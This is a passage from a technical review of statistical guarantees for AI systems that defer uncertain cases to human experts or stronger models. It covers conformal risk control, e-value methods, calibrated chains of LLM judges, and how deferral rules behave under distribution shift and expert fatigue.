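90% confidence is enough for the whole list, however long it is, because the scan can select a threshold whose true error rate exceeds 10% only if it first passes the strictest such threshold. The hospital does not know which threshold that is, but the calibration data do not affect which one it is, so the probability that the scan passes it is at most 10%.

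Kotte (2026) points out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that this argument doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens. If the rate goes up and down, the scan may stop too early and automate fewer cases than it could. In the table, the threshold of 0.80 would have passed, but the hospital isn't allowed to go back to it. A list that begins with a very strict threshold can also fail at the first step because too few calibration cases lie above it.

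### Conformal risk control

A hospital that only needs a guarantee on average over calibration sets can use a smaller margin. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction from missed answers to any bounded loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. The overall automated error has this property. A scan's loss is one if the system automates it and the model is wrong, and zero otherwise, so a stricter threshold can only change a one to a zero. The method takes the loosest threshold that satisfies

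$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where n now counts all calibration scans and k counts the automated errors among them. With 999 calibration scans and a limit of 3%, the threshold may allow 29 automated errors. The extra one in the numerator stands for the new scan, as if the model were certain to get it wrong.

The proof uses an imaginary threshold, the loosest one the hospital could choose with at most 30 automated errors among all 1,000 scans if it already knew the new scan's correct diagnosis. This threshold does not depend on the order of the scans, and the new scan is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at this threshold is at most 3%. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the hospital chooses it by counting the new scan as an error whether or not it is one. A stricter threshold cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss at the real threshold is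 also at most 3%.

The method keeps the expected loss close to the permitted limit. If the cases are independent and the losses meet a continuity condition, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), or 2.8% in the example. The loss still varies between calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

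The last step of the proof fails for the error rate among automated cases, because deferring more cases can raise that rate. Suppose the system automates 600 scans and gets 30 wrong, a rate of 5%. If a stricter threshold defers 100 scans that the system got right, 30 errors remain among 500 scans, and the rate rises to 6%.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) expresses this rate as an average loss, so that similar methods can apply. A case has a loss of one if the system automates it wrongly, zero if it automates it correctly and α if it defers it. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among automated cases is at most α. When a stricter threshold defers a case, the loss falls from one to α if the model was wrong but rises from zero to α if it was right.

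Angelopoulos and colleagues had already shown that their algorithm can miss its target by almost any amount if the loss can both rise and fall as the threshold changes. The cause is again that, among many thresholds, an unsafe one can appear safe by luck. In their counterexample, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) examines in detail, the errors at each threshold are independent of those at the others. Suppose there are 100 thresholds, each with a true error rate of 15%, and the limit is 10%. With 100 calibration cases, each threshold has about a 5.5% chance of appearing safe, so the chance that at least one does is above 99%. Real thresholds share most of their cases, so their errors are unlikely to be independent in this way.

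The 2022 paper suggested repairing each loss by replacing it with the largest value it takes at any stricter threshold. This works well when the loss is nearly monotone in the threshold, but it is useless for the error rate among automated cases. A correctly automated case would have a loss of α instead of zero, since some stricter threshold would defer it. Correct cases could then no longer offset the errors, and the method would defer everything.

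Aldirawi and colleagues keep the original algorithm, restrict it to a finite list of thresholds and calculate how far the average loss can exceed the target. For 100 thresholds, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 with 10,000. Using 200 thresholds raises the 10,000-case figure only to 1.9. The excess shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(\text{number of thresholds})/n}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, and they prove that no better rate holds for this algorithm in general. These figures apply to the average loss, and dividing them by the automation rate converts them to the error rate among automated cases. If the system automates 60% of cases, 1.8 points become 3.

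Angelopoulos gets smaller corrections from stability, meaning how little the chosen threshold changes when one calibration case is removed. If the change is small, the threshold chosen without the new case is close to the one that the hospital would have chosen with it, and the earlier proof holds up to a small error. Let K be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the threshold moves when any one case drops out. For α up to 50%, the average loss exceeds the target by at most

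$$\frac{2(1 - \alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n + 1}.$$

With 999 calibration cases, a 10% target and an average K of 5, this is 0.9 percentage points. K tends to be small when the model's confidence ranks cases sensibly.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos used 1,000 calibration images and aimed for 90% accuracy among the images handled automatically. He estimated the excess loss at 0.6 percentage points. The uncorrected algorithm's accuracy was slightly below 90%, and the corrected algorithm's was slightly above. Learn-then-Test, a general method for testing thresholds at a chosen confidence level, was much more cautious, partly because it gives a stronger guarantee, and its results varied more. The corrected algorithm has no complete finite-sample proof, because Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling the calibration set and has not proved that such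 estimates are always reliable.

### SCoRE: guarantees from e-values

Bai and Jin's method, SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values), can limit the average of either the overall automated error or the automated-case error rate, and it has an extension to covariate shift. The loss can be any number between zero and one, such as how far an AI-written radiology report departs from an expert's. To limit the automated-case error rate, SCoRE takes a batch of new cases and divides the total loss on the automated cases by the number of automated cases, counting the ratio as zero if there are none. It then limits the expected ratio.

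Its main tool is an e-value, a non-negative number E for each new case. If L is the unknown loss from automating that case, the e-value must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[L \cdot E] \le 1.$$

High e-values therefore cannot often coincide with high losses. To limit the overall automated error, the system automates a case when E is at least 1/α. For such a case, αE is at least 1, so the loss L is at most αLE, and the expected loss from automated cases is at most α.

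To construct an e-value, pretend that the new case's loss is known. Choose a threshold from the n calibration cases and the new case together, without regard to their order, and let $A_i$ be one if case i lies on the automated side and zero otherwise. Then set

$$E = \frac{(n+1)\,A_{n+1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i A_i}.$$

Multiplying this by the new case's loss gives n + 1 times that case's share of the total automated loss. The shares of all n + 1 cases add up to one and, because the cases are exchangeable, each has the same expected value, 1/(n + 1). The product therefore has an expected value of one. Since the new case's loss is unknown, SCoRE tries every possible value and keeps the smallest E. When the answer can only be right or wrong, it is enough to assume the model is wrong. For the overall automated error, this leads to the same decisions as conformal risk control.

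SCoRE limits the error rate among automated cases in a batch of N cases by finding the largest k for which at least k cases have an e-value of N/(αk) or more, and automating those cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 new scans and sets the error limit, α, at 10%. Automating 50 scans requires e-values of at least 100 / (0.1 × 50) = 20. If the hospital has 999 calibration scans and 49 are errors on the automated side of the threshold, the e-value is 1,000 / (49 + 1) = 20, which just meets the requirement. About 5% of all scans are automated errors and 50% of new scans are automated, so about 10% of automated scans are errors.

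The confidence score can come from a learned deferral rule, as long as its developer trained it on data other than the calibration cases. The score is then a fixed function applied in the same way to calibration cases and new cases, so the pairs of scores and losses remain exchangeable. A score trained on the calibration cases could overfit, giving low confidence to the ones the model gets wrong without doing the same for new cases. The calibration set would then show few errors above the threshold, while new cases could contain many. As with prediction sets, a poor score does not break the guarantee, but it reduces the automation rate.

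With enough calibration data, ranking cases by expected loss automates the most cases. For right-or-wrong answers, the expected loss is the probability of an error. If some cases are more valuable to automate than others, the best score for limiting the overall automated error is the expected loss divided by the case's value. For limiting the automated-case error rate, the best score is the expected loss minus α, divided by the case's value. In Bai and Jin's real datasets, accounting for value made little difference because it hardly changed the ranking.

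SCoRE was tested on predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care and on AI-written chest X-ray reports, with only 100 calibration cases for the reports. Over repeated random splits, both kinds of error stayed within their limits on average. In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases, methods that use Hoeffding-type margins for all thresholds at once were also valid but automated far fewer cases. SCoRE's basic version for limiting the error rate among automated cases was also too cautious in the simulations. Dividing all e-values in a batch by the same random number between zero and one preserves the guarantee and automates more cases, but which cases a person sees then depends partly on chance.

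Counting the error rate as zero in batches with no automated cases can hide errors. If a system automates nothing in half its batches and gets 20% of automated cases wrong in the other half, its average error rate across batches is 10%, which meets a 10% limit. This matters less in large batches, because the expected error rate per batch approaches the error rate among all automated cases.

### The least a system must defer

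If the model's error rate on all cases is above the target, some deferral is unavoidable, whatever the method. Suppose the model is wrong on a share m of cases, the limit on the automated-case error rate is a, with a below m, and the system automates a share p. Automated errors then make up at most ap of all cases. The remaining errors must be among the deferred cases, which make up 1 − p. Therefore

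$$m \le ap + (1 - p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1 - p \ge \frac{m - a}{1 - a}.$$

In Kotte's tests, a language model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% at finding names in news text. To reduce the error rate among automated cases to 10%, it would have to defer at least 0.14 / 0.90 = 15.6% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases with 240 errors, an ideal rule would defer 156 of the errors and leave 84 among the 844 automated cases, just under 10%. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 42% and would have to defer at least 35.6%. If the 10% limit instead applies to automated errors as a share of all cases, the minimum is the model's error rate minus the limit, or 14% for the larger model.

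Reaching the minimum requires a rule that defers only wrong answers. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate among automated cases stays at 24% at every threshold, so the system has to defer everything. Kotte measured how well six scores separate good outputs from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement among repeated answers from the same model ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, depending on the dataset. A score computed from the model's token probabilities ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 on seven of the eight datasets.

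### How often language-model outputs pass

Kotte applied fixed-sequence testing at 90% confidence to six open-weight models on eight datasets. The tasks were finding names, answering questions, multiple-choice classification and extracting data into JSON, a structured text format. Each of the 716 configurations combined a model, a dataset, a score and a target error rate of at most 20%. A configuration counted as certified if at least one threshold passed the test.

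He compared three upper bounds. The first is a slightly more cautious version of the Hoeffding bound above. The second, the empirical Bernstein bound, is tighter when the losses vary little. The third comes from a betting game in which a player starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the error rate is below the target. If the rate is at or above the target, the bets cannot make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%. Reaching ten units therefore certifies the threshold.

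| Bound | Certified configurations | Error-free cases needed for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 150 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 71 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | At least 49 |

The last column follows from the formulas and helps explain the order. It also suggests that the scan's design caused some of the failures. The scan starts at the strictest threshold with at least 20 calibration cases above it. If there are fewer than 49 cases above that threshold, none of the bounds can pass a 10% target even if every output is correct, so the scan stops immediately.

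The models' error rates were a larger obstacle. For JSON extraction, the average error was 3.3%, and Kotte could certify outputs without any deferral. For one set of open questions, the average error was 80%, and nothing could be certified even at a 20% target. The betting bound certified 72 of the 88 configurations whose losses varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. When the target was relaxed to 40%, the best bound certified 28% of configurations for names, 13% for questions and 19% for classification. The Hoeffding bound certified the most configurations overall at that target, so no bound is best at every target.

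The certificates were reliable on new cases from the same datasets, but not when Kotte tested them on different datasets. In the main split, no certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, one of 409 certificates from the betting bound failed.

### Chains and panels of AI judges

The fallback for a deferred case can be a stronger model with its own deferral rule. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a chain of such models to predict which of two AI-written texts most people would prefer. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is not confident enough either, the chain gives no verdict. The calibration method works with any judges, though these three models are now old.

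Jung and colleagues use a chain of three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and set each judge's threshold by fixed-sequence testing with an exact binomial bound. They calibrate GPT-3.5 only on the pairs that Mistral-7B deferred, and GPT-4 only on the pairs that both earlier judges deferred. For 90% confidence in the whole chain, each of the three tests can have at most a 3.3% chance of failing. The chain's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so if each judge meets the target, the chain does too.

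The judges' own confidence was unreliable. Even GPT-4 greatly overestimated how often people would agree with it. Jung and colleagues instead estimated confidence by showing each judge examples of several annotators' preferences, prompting it to predict each annotator's choice, and averaging the predictions. This halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy.

One experiment on summaries of online posts had a target of 90% agreement with people and was repeated on 1,000 random splits, each with 500 calibration pairs.

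| Method | Pairs with a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold with under 10% observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chain with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The method without a safety margin missed its target in more than half of the splits. The chain met the target at about the rate the theory guarantees, while deciding only two percentage points fewer of the pairs.

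On chatbot conversations with an 85% target, the chain gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs, and GPT-4 made 17.5% of those verdicts. GPT-4 alone disagreed with people on 21.5% of pairs, so with a perfect confidence score it could have met the target by deferring 7.6%. The chain deferred 36.8%, which shows how much an imperfect score can reduce automation. The financial savings also depend on the confidence method. With one simulated annotator and an 80% target, the chain cost 21.5% as much as a single GPT-4 judgement per pair. With five annotators and an 85% target, it cost 2.8 times as much.

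Handing the remaining pairs to a person would not always settle them, because people disagree more about these pairs. Jung and colleagues collected several human judgements per pair and found that, on average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs that the chain decided, compared with 82% on pairs that it deferred.

Several judges can also vote on the same case. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) used panels of three AI judges that give a verdict if a majority agrees and otherwise defer to a person. They calibrated the panels with conformal risk control at a 10% limit on 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies. A panel made up of one model with varied prompts decided more pairs than a single judge on all three kinds of conversation. For emotional support, the panel decided 97.3% of pairs and the single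 judge 81.5%.

The limit applies to automated errors as a share of all cases. Dividing the reported error by the automation rate gives the approximate error rate among the panel's verdicts.

| Conversation type | Automation rate | Overall automated error | Automated-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 97.3% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Social chat | 49.5% | 9.7% | 19.6% |
| Dialogue comprehension | 56.6% | 8.2% | 14.5% |

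In social chat, nearly one verdict in five was wrong, even though the panel met its 10% limit.

Panels of different models are harder to calibrate because their scores have different scales. A threshold of about 0.05 may suit one judge and 0.20 another, so with a shared threshold some judges almost never vote. Calibrating each judge separately and then combining their votes broke the guarantee, and the overall automated error rose to between 11.8% and 15.4%. This happened because the thresholds were set on individual verdicts, while users rely on the panel's vote. Cheng and colleagues therefore use separate calibration only to fix the ratios between the judges' thresholds, and then scale all the thresholds by one number calibrated on the panel's vote. This kept the error within 10%. However, they estimate the ratios on the same cases that set the final scale, and a strict proof requires separate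 data for the ratios, as it does for a learned score. The effect of reusing the cases is probably small because there are only three ratios to estimate.

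## What happens to learned deferral rules when the inputs or the experts change?

A calibrated threshold limits errors only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. To test how deferral rules behave when the cases or the experts change, researchers have corrupted images, altered bank records, left whole subjects out of training and simulated experts who tire.

### Eye images with noise, blur and a new camera

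In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% showed glaucoma, which gradually destroys nerve fibres and can cause blindness. They trained on 70% of the images, tested on 10%, and used the same type of image network for every method.

They compared two learned rules with five measures of uncertainty. For the one-stage rule, they trained the classifier and a "defer" output together. For the two-stage rule, they first trained several classifiers, then a small network that uses the classifiers' outputs to pick a diagnosis or "defer". The simplest uncertainty measure is how close a single network's probability is to 50%. The other four measure how much ten outputs for the same image vary, and each gets those outputs from a different source: separately trained networks, one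 network with random parts switched off (dropout), a network that learns a distribution over its weights (a Bayesian neural network), or weights sampled around those that training passed through (SWAG).

A system that called every eye healthy would be 97% accurate, so Wundram and Baumgartner used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on diseased eyes and on healthy eyes. A good rule defers the images the model gets wrong, so balanced accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the rule defers more.

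On clean images, both learned rules did well at first as the deferral rate rose, then got worse, one at about 15% deferral and the other at about 40%. The two-stage rule had learned to defer mostly diseased eyes, whether or not the model was right about them. Signs of disease predict error fairly well, because without deferral this model was right on 98.1% of healthy eyes and only 44.2% of diseased ones. But the same signs also help the model recognise the disease. Suppose the model detects 132 of 300 diseased eyes, and the rule defers 100 of those and 50 that the model missed. Accuracy on the remaining diseased eyes then falls from 44% to 21% (32 of 150). A clinic may be glad to have doctors examine the deferred eyes, but this does not help the remaining patients whom the model wrongly calls healthy.

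Both learned rules were also very sensitive to the penalty for deferral. The two-stage rule's loss is the softmax loss with a fixed weight β in place of the record of whether the expert was right. By the same calculation as before, ideal training produces a rule that defers when the largest class probability is below β. If that probability is between 0.98 and 0.99 for half of all images, raising β from 0.98 to 0.99 makes the rule defer those images too. Each change of β also requires retraining. Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten versions of each rule and still found few settings that gave high deferral rates.

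They then added noise or blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Blur had little effect. On noisy images, the two-stage rule's balanced accuracy fell with every increase in deferral, because the rule deferred images that the model had classified correctly. With the one-stage rule, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes reduced the number of deferrals. The uncertainty measures did better overall, and SWAG did best.

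When dropout was used to measure uncertainty, balanced accuracy fell as more cases were deferred, even on clean images. On noisy images, only SWAG and the Bayesian network behaved as they should, but the Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so close together that a usable threshold would depend on the fourth or fifth decimal place. With other measures, a small change in the threshold sometimes caused every case to be deferred.

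No method could cope with photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data.

| Method | Diseased eyes detected, original data | Balanced accuracy, original data | Diseased eyes detected, new camera | Balanced accuracy, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 53.2% | 73.5% | 4.2% | 44.4% |
| Separately trained networks | 49.4% | 73.5% | 4.2% | 50.8% |
| SWAG | 70.5% | 76.6% | 70.8% | 46.1% |
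| Bayesian network | 39.0% | 67.4% | 16.7% | 54.1% |
| Dropout | 64.6% | 76.6% | 29.2% | 55.2% |
| One-stage learned rule | 64.3% | 74.6% | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| Two-stage learned rule | 44.2% | 71.1% | 0% | 49.6% |

These figures are for the models without deferral. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. SWAG still detected most diseased eyes, but it classified nearly four in five healthy eyes as diseased. Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on these images because no model was usable. The noise and blur results are therefore weak evidence about the most realistic change in the study.

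The comparison covers one dataset and two learned rules. Neither rule receives information about a particular doctor's accuracy, so neither could benefit from the main advantage of learning to defer, which is accounting for where the expert is strong. Other learned rules may also be more robust. Soen and colleagues report that their second-stage rule performed robustly across various datasets and corruptions.

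### Bank applications unlike the training data

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system whose data can change should switch deferral policies when the model is uncertain because a case is unfamiliar. They tested this on fraud detection, which Pearson's 2024 thesis of the same title describes in detail.

The data are a million synthetic bank account applications spanning eight months, modelled on real ones. A separate model flagged about 29,000 applications as suspicious, 12% of them fraudulent, and the system divided these between a classifier and up to five simulated experts. The data changed little from month to month, so Pearson altered 20% of the test applications by adding random noise to numerical values and randomly switching categories.

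On unaltered applications, the classifier scored a fraudulent application higher than a legitimate one 68% of the time, under the study's cost weighting. On the most heavily altered applications, it did so 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The average gap between the classifier's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies grew from 5.6 to 36.2 percentage points. A deferral rule that compares the classifier's probability with an expert's is then relying on an uninformative estimate from the classifier.

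The switching method uses conformal prediction based on density, which is how closely past cases surround a new one. It sets a density threshold for fraud so that a share α of past frauds fall below it, and sets one for legitimate applications in the same way. A new application that falls below both thresholds has an empty prediction set and goes straight to an expert, preferably the one with the best average record. All other applications go through an ordinary learned deferral rule. An empty set here indicates that an application is unlike past cases, whereas with probabilities as the score it would often indicate ambiguity. If α is 2%, at most about 2% of familiar applications should have empty sets, so if 20% of a batch do, the applications have probably changed.

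Pearson also tested a softer remedy, which shrinks the classifier's scores towards 50:50 where past cases are sparse and moves each expert's estimated accuracy towards that expert's average. The table shows weighted errors per 100 applications, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.056. Five experts handled 40% of the applications.

| Alteration | Switching | Softer adjustment | Learned rule alone | Novelty rule alone | Random deferral |
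|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categories only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| All fields, low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| All fields, medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| All fields, high | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

At the highest noise level, the learned rule alone cost only 3% less than random deferral, while switching cost 21% less. When only the numbers changed, switching and the learned rule cost practically the same. Switching cost less at high noise than at medium noise, probably because heavily altered applications are easier to recognise, so a subtle change may do more damage than a drastic one.

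The simulated experts suffered less from the noise than the classifier did, which favours any method that sends altered cases to them. A real analyst would also lose information if an application's fields were scrambled. The system also adjusts α for each batch to make good use of the experts' limited time, so α is not an error limit here. On the altered data, the prediction sets contained the right answer less often than 1 − α.

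*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in an environmental case study, where the model's estimated error risk can be far too low on a new river. If a case lies further from the training data than 95% of the training cases do, the system treats the chance of error as at least one half. If the reviewer is perfect, the system then defers whenever a review costs less than half as much as an error. The safeguard fails when the correct answers change but the inputs look the same, or when the distance measure misses a change in the inputs.

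### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Deferral from one AI model to another raises the same problem. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a confidence threshold is enough when the small model is least confident on the questions where the larger model has the greatest advantage.

New questions can break that condition. Suppose the small model is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and the larger model on 97% and 85%. Deferring gains 2 points on easy questions and 25 on hard ones, so a confidence threshold correctly defers the hard ones. Then users start asking about a new topic, on which the small model is 95% confident but only 50% accurate, and the larger model is 80% accurate. Deferring these questions would gain 30 points, more than on any others, but the threshold lets the small model answer them all. If the larger model is also only 50% accurate on the new topic,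 deferring to it gains nothing, so the questions should go to a person.

Language models can be confidently wrong even without a change in topic. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied a popular uncertainty measure based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. For Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, many wrong answers to trivia questions had an uncertainty of zero because every sampled answer contained the same mistake. No threshold on this measure can separate them from correct answers with the same score. For another small model answering biomedical questions, thresholds tuned to meet strict error targets produced error rates well above those targets. Adding a second predictor, trained on the model's internal activity to recognise correct answers, generally helped. The four models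 tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail differently.

Routers choose among several language models before any of them answers. *LLM Router* (2026) tested a router that uses a model's internal activity as the model processes the question. When the router was trained on science and technology questions and tested on humanities and social sciences, it lost 0.74 percentage points of accuracy compared with a test on familiar questions. The loss was 11.43 points when Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam, was removed from the training data. The router still ranked the models better than routers based on the question's text.

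The size of the change therefore matters a great deal, but a small loss does not show that routing is worthwhile. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), when cost was ignored, no router was more accurate on unfamiliar data than the best single model. To do better, a router must find questions that the best model gets wrong and a weaker model gets right. Which questions these are may depend on chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *False Floors* (2026) describes a related problem in safety evaluations. The routing method distributed prompts among models when the data was split at random, but settled on a single model with held-out data. Routers may still save money in these conditions by using cheaper models.

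Few routing methods come with an evaluation on changed data, according to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). The survey also describes routers that choose the most expensive model more often as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do, and routers that become outdated when the available models change.

### Experts whose accuracy changes

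A person's accuracy can change within hours. Besides the drop in radiologists' specificity between early and late morning, Mou and colleagues cite a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' drafts became less similar to the final versions over the day, with a partial recovery around midday that was smaller towards the end of the week. Similarity of text is only a rough indication of diagnostic accuracy. Mou and colleagues also examined 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small photographs, a simple task in which large declines were rare. Only 18 people became more than 10 percentage points less accurate from the first half to the second, and 9 of those had failed the dataset's attention checks.

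A change in the expert's accuracy should alter a deferral decision only if it changes whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on a scan, and the radiologist has a 95% chance in the morning and an 85% chance in the afternoon. The system should defer the scan to the radiologist in the morning and leave it to the model in the afternoon. If the radiologist's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, the system should defer the scan at both times, so tracking the decline would not improve its decisions.

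Mou and colleagues' history-aware rule uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases. At each step, the network takes in the new case and the latest known result for the expert (right or wrong), and outputs the score for "defer". The expert's result is known only for deferred cases, so the network reuses the latest one until the next deferral. They train the network with the softmax loss, summed over a whole session. A simpler version ignores the expert's results and has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session.

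The standard rule in the comparison receives no information about time. The simulated experts followed accuracy curves either taken from three of the photograph labellers or invented for a hate speech detection task.

| Simulated expert | Standard rule | History-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: collapse late in the session | 90.38% | 93.70% |
| Photographs: temporary lapse | 91.51% | 93.66% |
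| Photographs: gradual late decline | 93.93% | 94.84% |
| Hate speech: steady decline | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Hate speech: improvement, then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.48% |
| Hate speech: improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

When Mou and colleagues replayed the three labellers' real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The smallest gain could be due to chance, because there were only 200 answers per person. Training still relied on simulated answers, and the researchers had picked the three people for their pronounced changes.

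For chest X-rays, the researchers combined the daily pattern from the trainee study with accuracies between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range of three real radiologists. These changes were too small to alter the deferral decisions, so they widened the range to between 50% and 100%. The chance that the system scored an X-ray with a given finding above one without it was then 83.6% under the rule that tracks these changes, compared with 79.2% under the standard rule. This shows that the rule can follow an expert whose accuracy changes a lot, but not that it would improve the work of a real radiology department.

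Most of the gain came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. On the photographs, withholding all results about the expert reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, because the position in the session already predicted the expert's accuracy. The rule did worse when the expert departed from the usual pattern. If the labeller with the temporary lapse became 15 points less accurate than usual for five images, the gain during those images fell from 2.15 points to 0.74. In sessions that ran longer than those in training, the history-aware rule could do worse than the standard one, by up to 1.58 points. The version with separate outputs reused its last one and stayed ahead of the standard rule throughout.

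At any given moment, the simulated experts were equally accurate on every case. Under that condition, according to Jitkrittum and colleagues' analysis, a confidence threshold is enough if the model's confidence is accurate. The threshold only has to change with the expert's accuracy, so the system defers cases below 95% confidence while the expert is 95% accurate and below 85% once accuracy has dropped to 85%. The experiments did not simulate an expert whose accuracy drops only on some kinds of cases, such as a tired radiologist who still reads fractures well but begins to miss small nodules. Deferring to that radiologist would require a more detailed rule.

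### Which failures a conformal threshold would catch

The failures in these experiments have four main causes. The effect of a conformal threshold depends on the cause, even if the calibration cases contain the same problem as the new ones.

| Mechanism | Example | Would the threshold catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is wrong on new inputs | Altered bank applications | Yes, by automating fewer cases |
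| The rule follows a shortcut | Two-stage glaucoma rule | In the total error rate, but not necessarily in a small group |
| The rule is sensitive to the deferral cost | Both learned glaucoma rules | Mostly, since an error limit replaces the cost |
| The estimate of the expert is outdated | Standard rule with a tired expert | Not with a limit on automated errors alone |

A threshold set during calibration does not adjust to problems that start later. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model is confidently wrong about many of its scans, the system will accept those wrong answers instead of deferring the cases. Had the calibration set included enough scans from the new scanner, the model's errors on them would have led to a stricter threshold. When confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, as with the trivia questions, a tested threshold may defer every case.

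Shortcuts are harder to notice when the disease is rare. Among 10,000 eyes, 300 of them diseased, the two-stage glaucoma model without deferral would make about 184 errors on healthy eyes and 167 on diseased ones, an overall error rate of 3.5%. A calibrated limit of 5% would let the clinic automate every case, even though the model misses more than half of the diseased eyes. To prevent this, the clinic needs a separate limit for diseased eyes, calibrated on images of diseased eyes.

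Setting an error limit largely solves the problem of choosing a deferral cost. The developer trains one model and moves a threshold on its score, so a stricter threshold can never automate more cases. Training ten models with ten different deferral costs gives no such guarantee, as the one-stage rule's reversals on noisy images show. Conformal risk control needs this guarantee, but fixed-sequence testing could still compare the ten models in an order chosen beforehand. Neither method helps when the scores are so close together that the smallest step in the threshold defers every case.

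A limit on automated errors does not cover the radiologist's mistakes, so a hospital that wants to limit the system error rate also needs the radiologist's answers on its calibration cases. If it picks these cases at random from all hours and the daily pattern repeats, the limit can hold on average over the day even if the error rate exceeds it every afternoon. If the radiologist's accuracy declines from week to week, the old answers no longer represent the new ones, and the average error rate can exceed the limit too.

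## Can a guarantee survive when new cases differ from the calibration data?

Suppose 500 of a hospital's calibration scans fall above its threshold for automation. The model is wrong on 2% of the 450 easy ones and 30% of the 50 hard ones. That makes 9 + 15 = 24 errors, an error rate of 4.8%, just inside a 5% limit. The hospital then begins to receive scans from intensive care, and half of the automated scans are now hard. The model is as accurate as before on each kind of scan, but its error rate on automated scans rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

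Only the mix of inputs has changed, so the hospital can still use the old records to correct its estimate. Those records include hard scans, but in a smaller proportion than the new cases do.

### Weighting the calibration cases

The correction weights each calibration scan by its density ratio. Easy scans have fallen from 90% to 50% of the automated cases, so each one counts 50/90 = 0.56 times. Hard scans have risen from 10% to 50%, so each one counts 5 times. The 24 errors have a weight of 9 × 0.56 + 15 × 5 = 80, out of a total weight of 500 for all the scans, which gives the correct error rate of 16%. The hospital can calculate this before it has any diagnoses for the new scans. If it tightens the threshold until only easy scans pass, the error rate falls to 2%, but the system automates half as many scans.

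Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of the total weight now rests on 50 scans. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of unweighted cases that would carry about the same information:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{500^2}{450 \times 0.56^2 + 50 \times 5^2} \approx 180.$$

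The rule of thumb somewhat understates the uncertainty here, because the scans with large weights also have the least predictable outcomes. The standard error of the 16% estimate is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 180 ordinary scans and 1.6 for 500. The margin in a high-probability guarantee can widen even more. With 500 cases and 90% confidence, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows from 4.8 to 24 percentage points, because a single error can now count five times as much. The margin grows less with bounds that use the observed variance.

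Tibshirani and colleagues built the same weights into conformal prediction sets. Let w(x) be the density ratio for input x. Each calibration score receives the share

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

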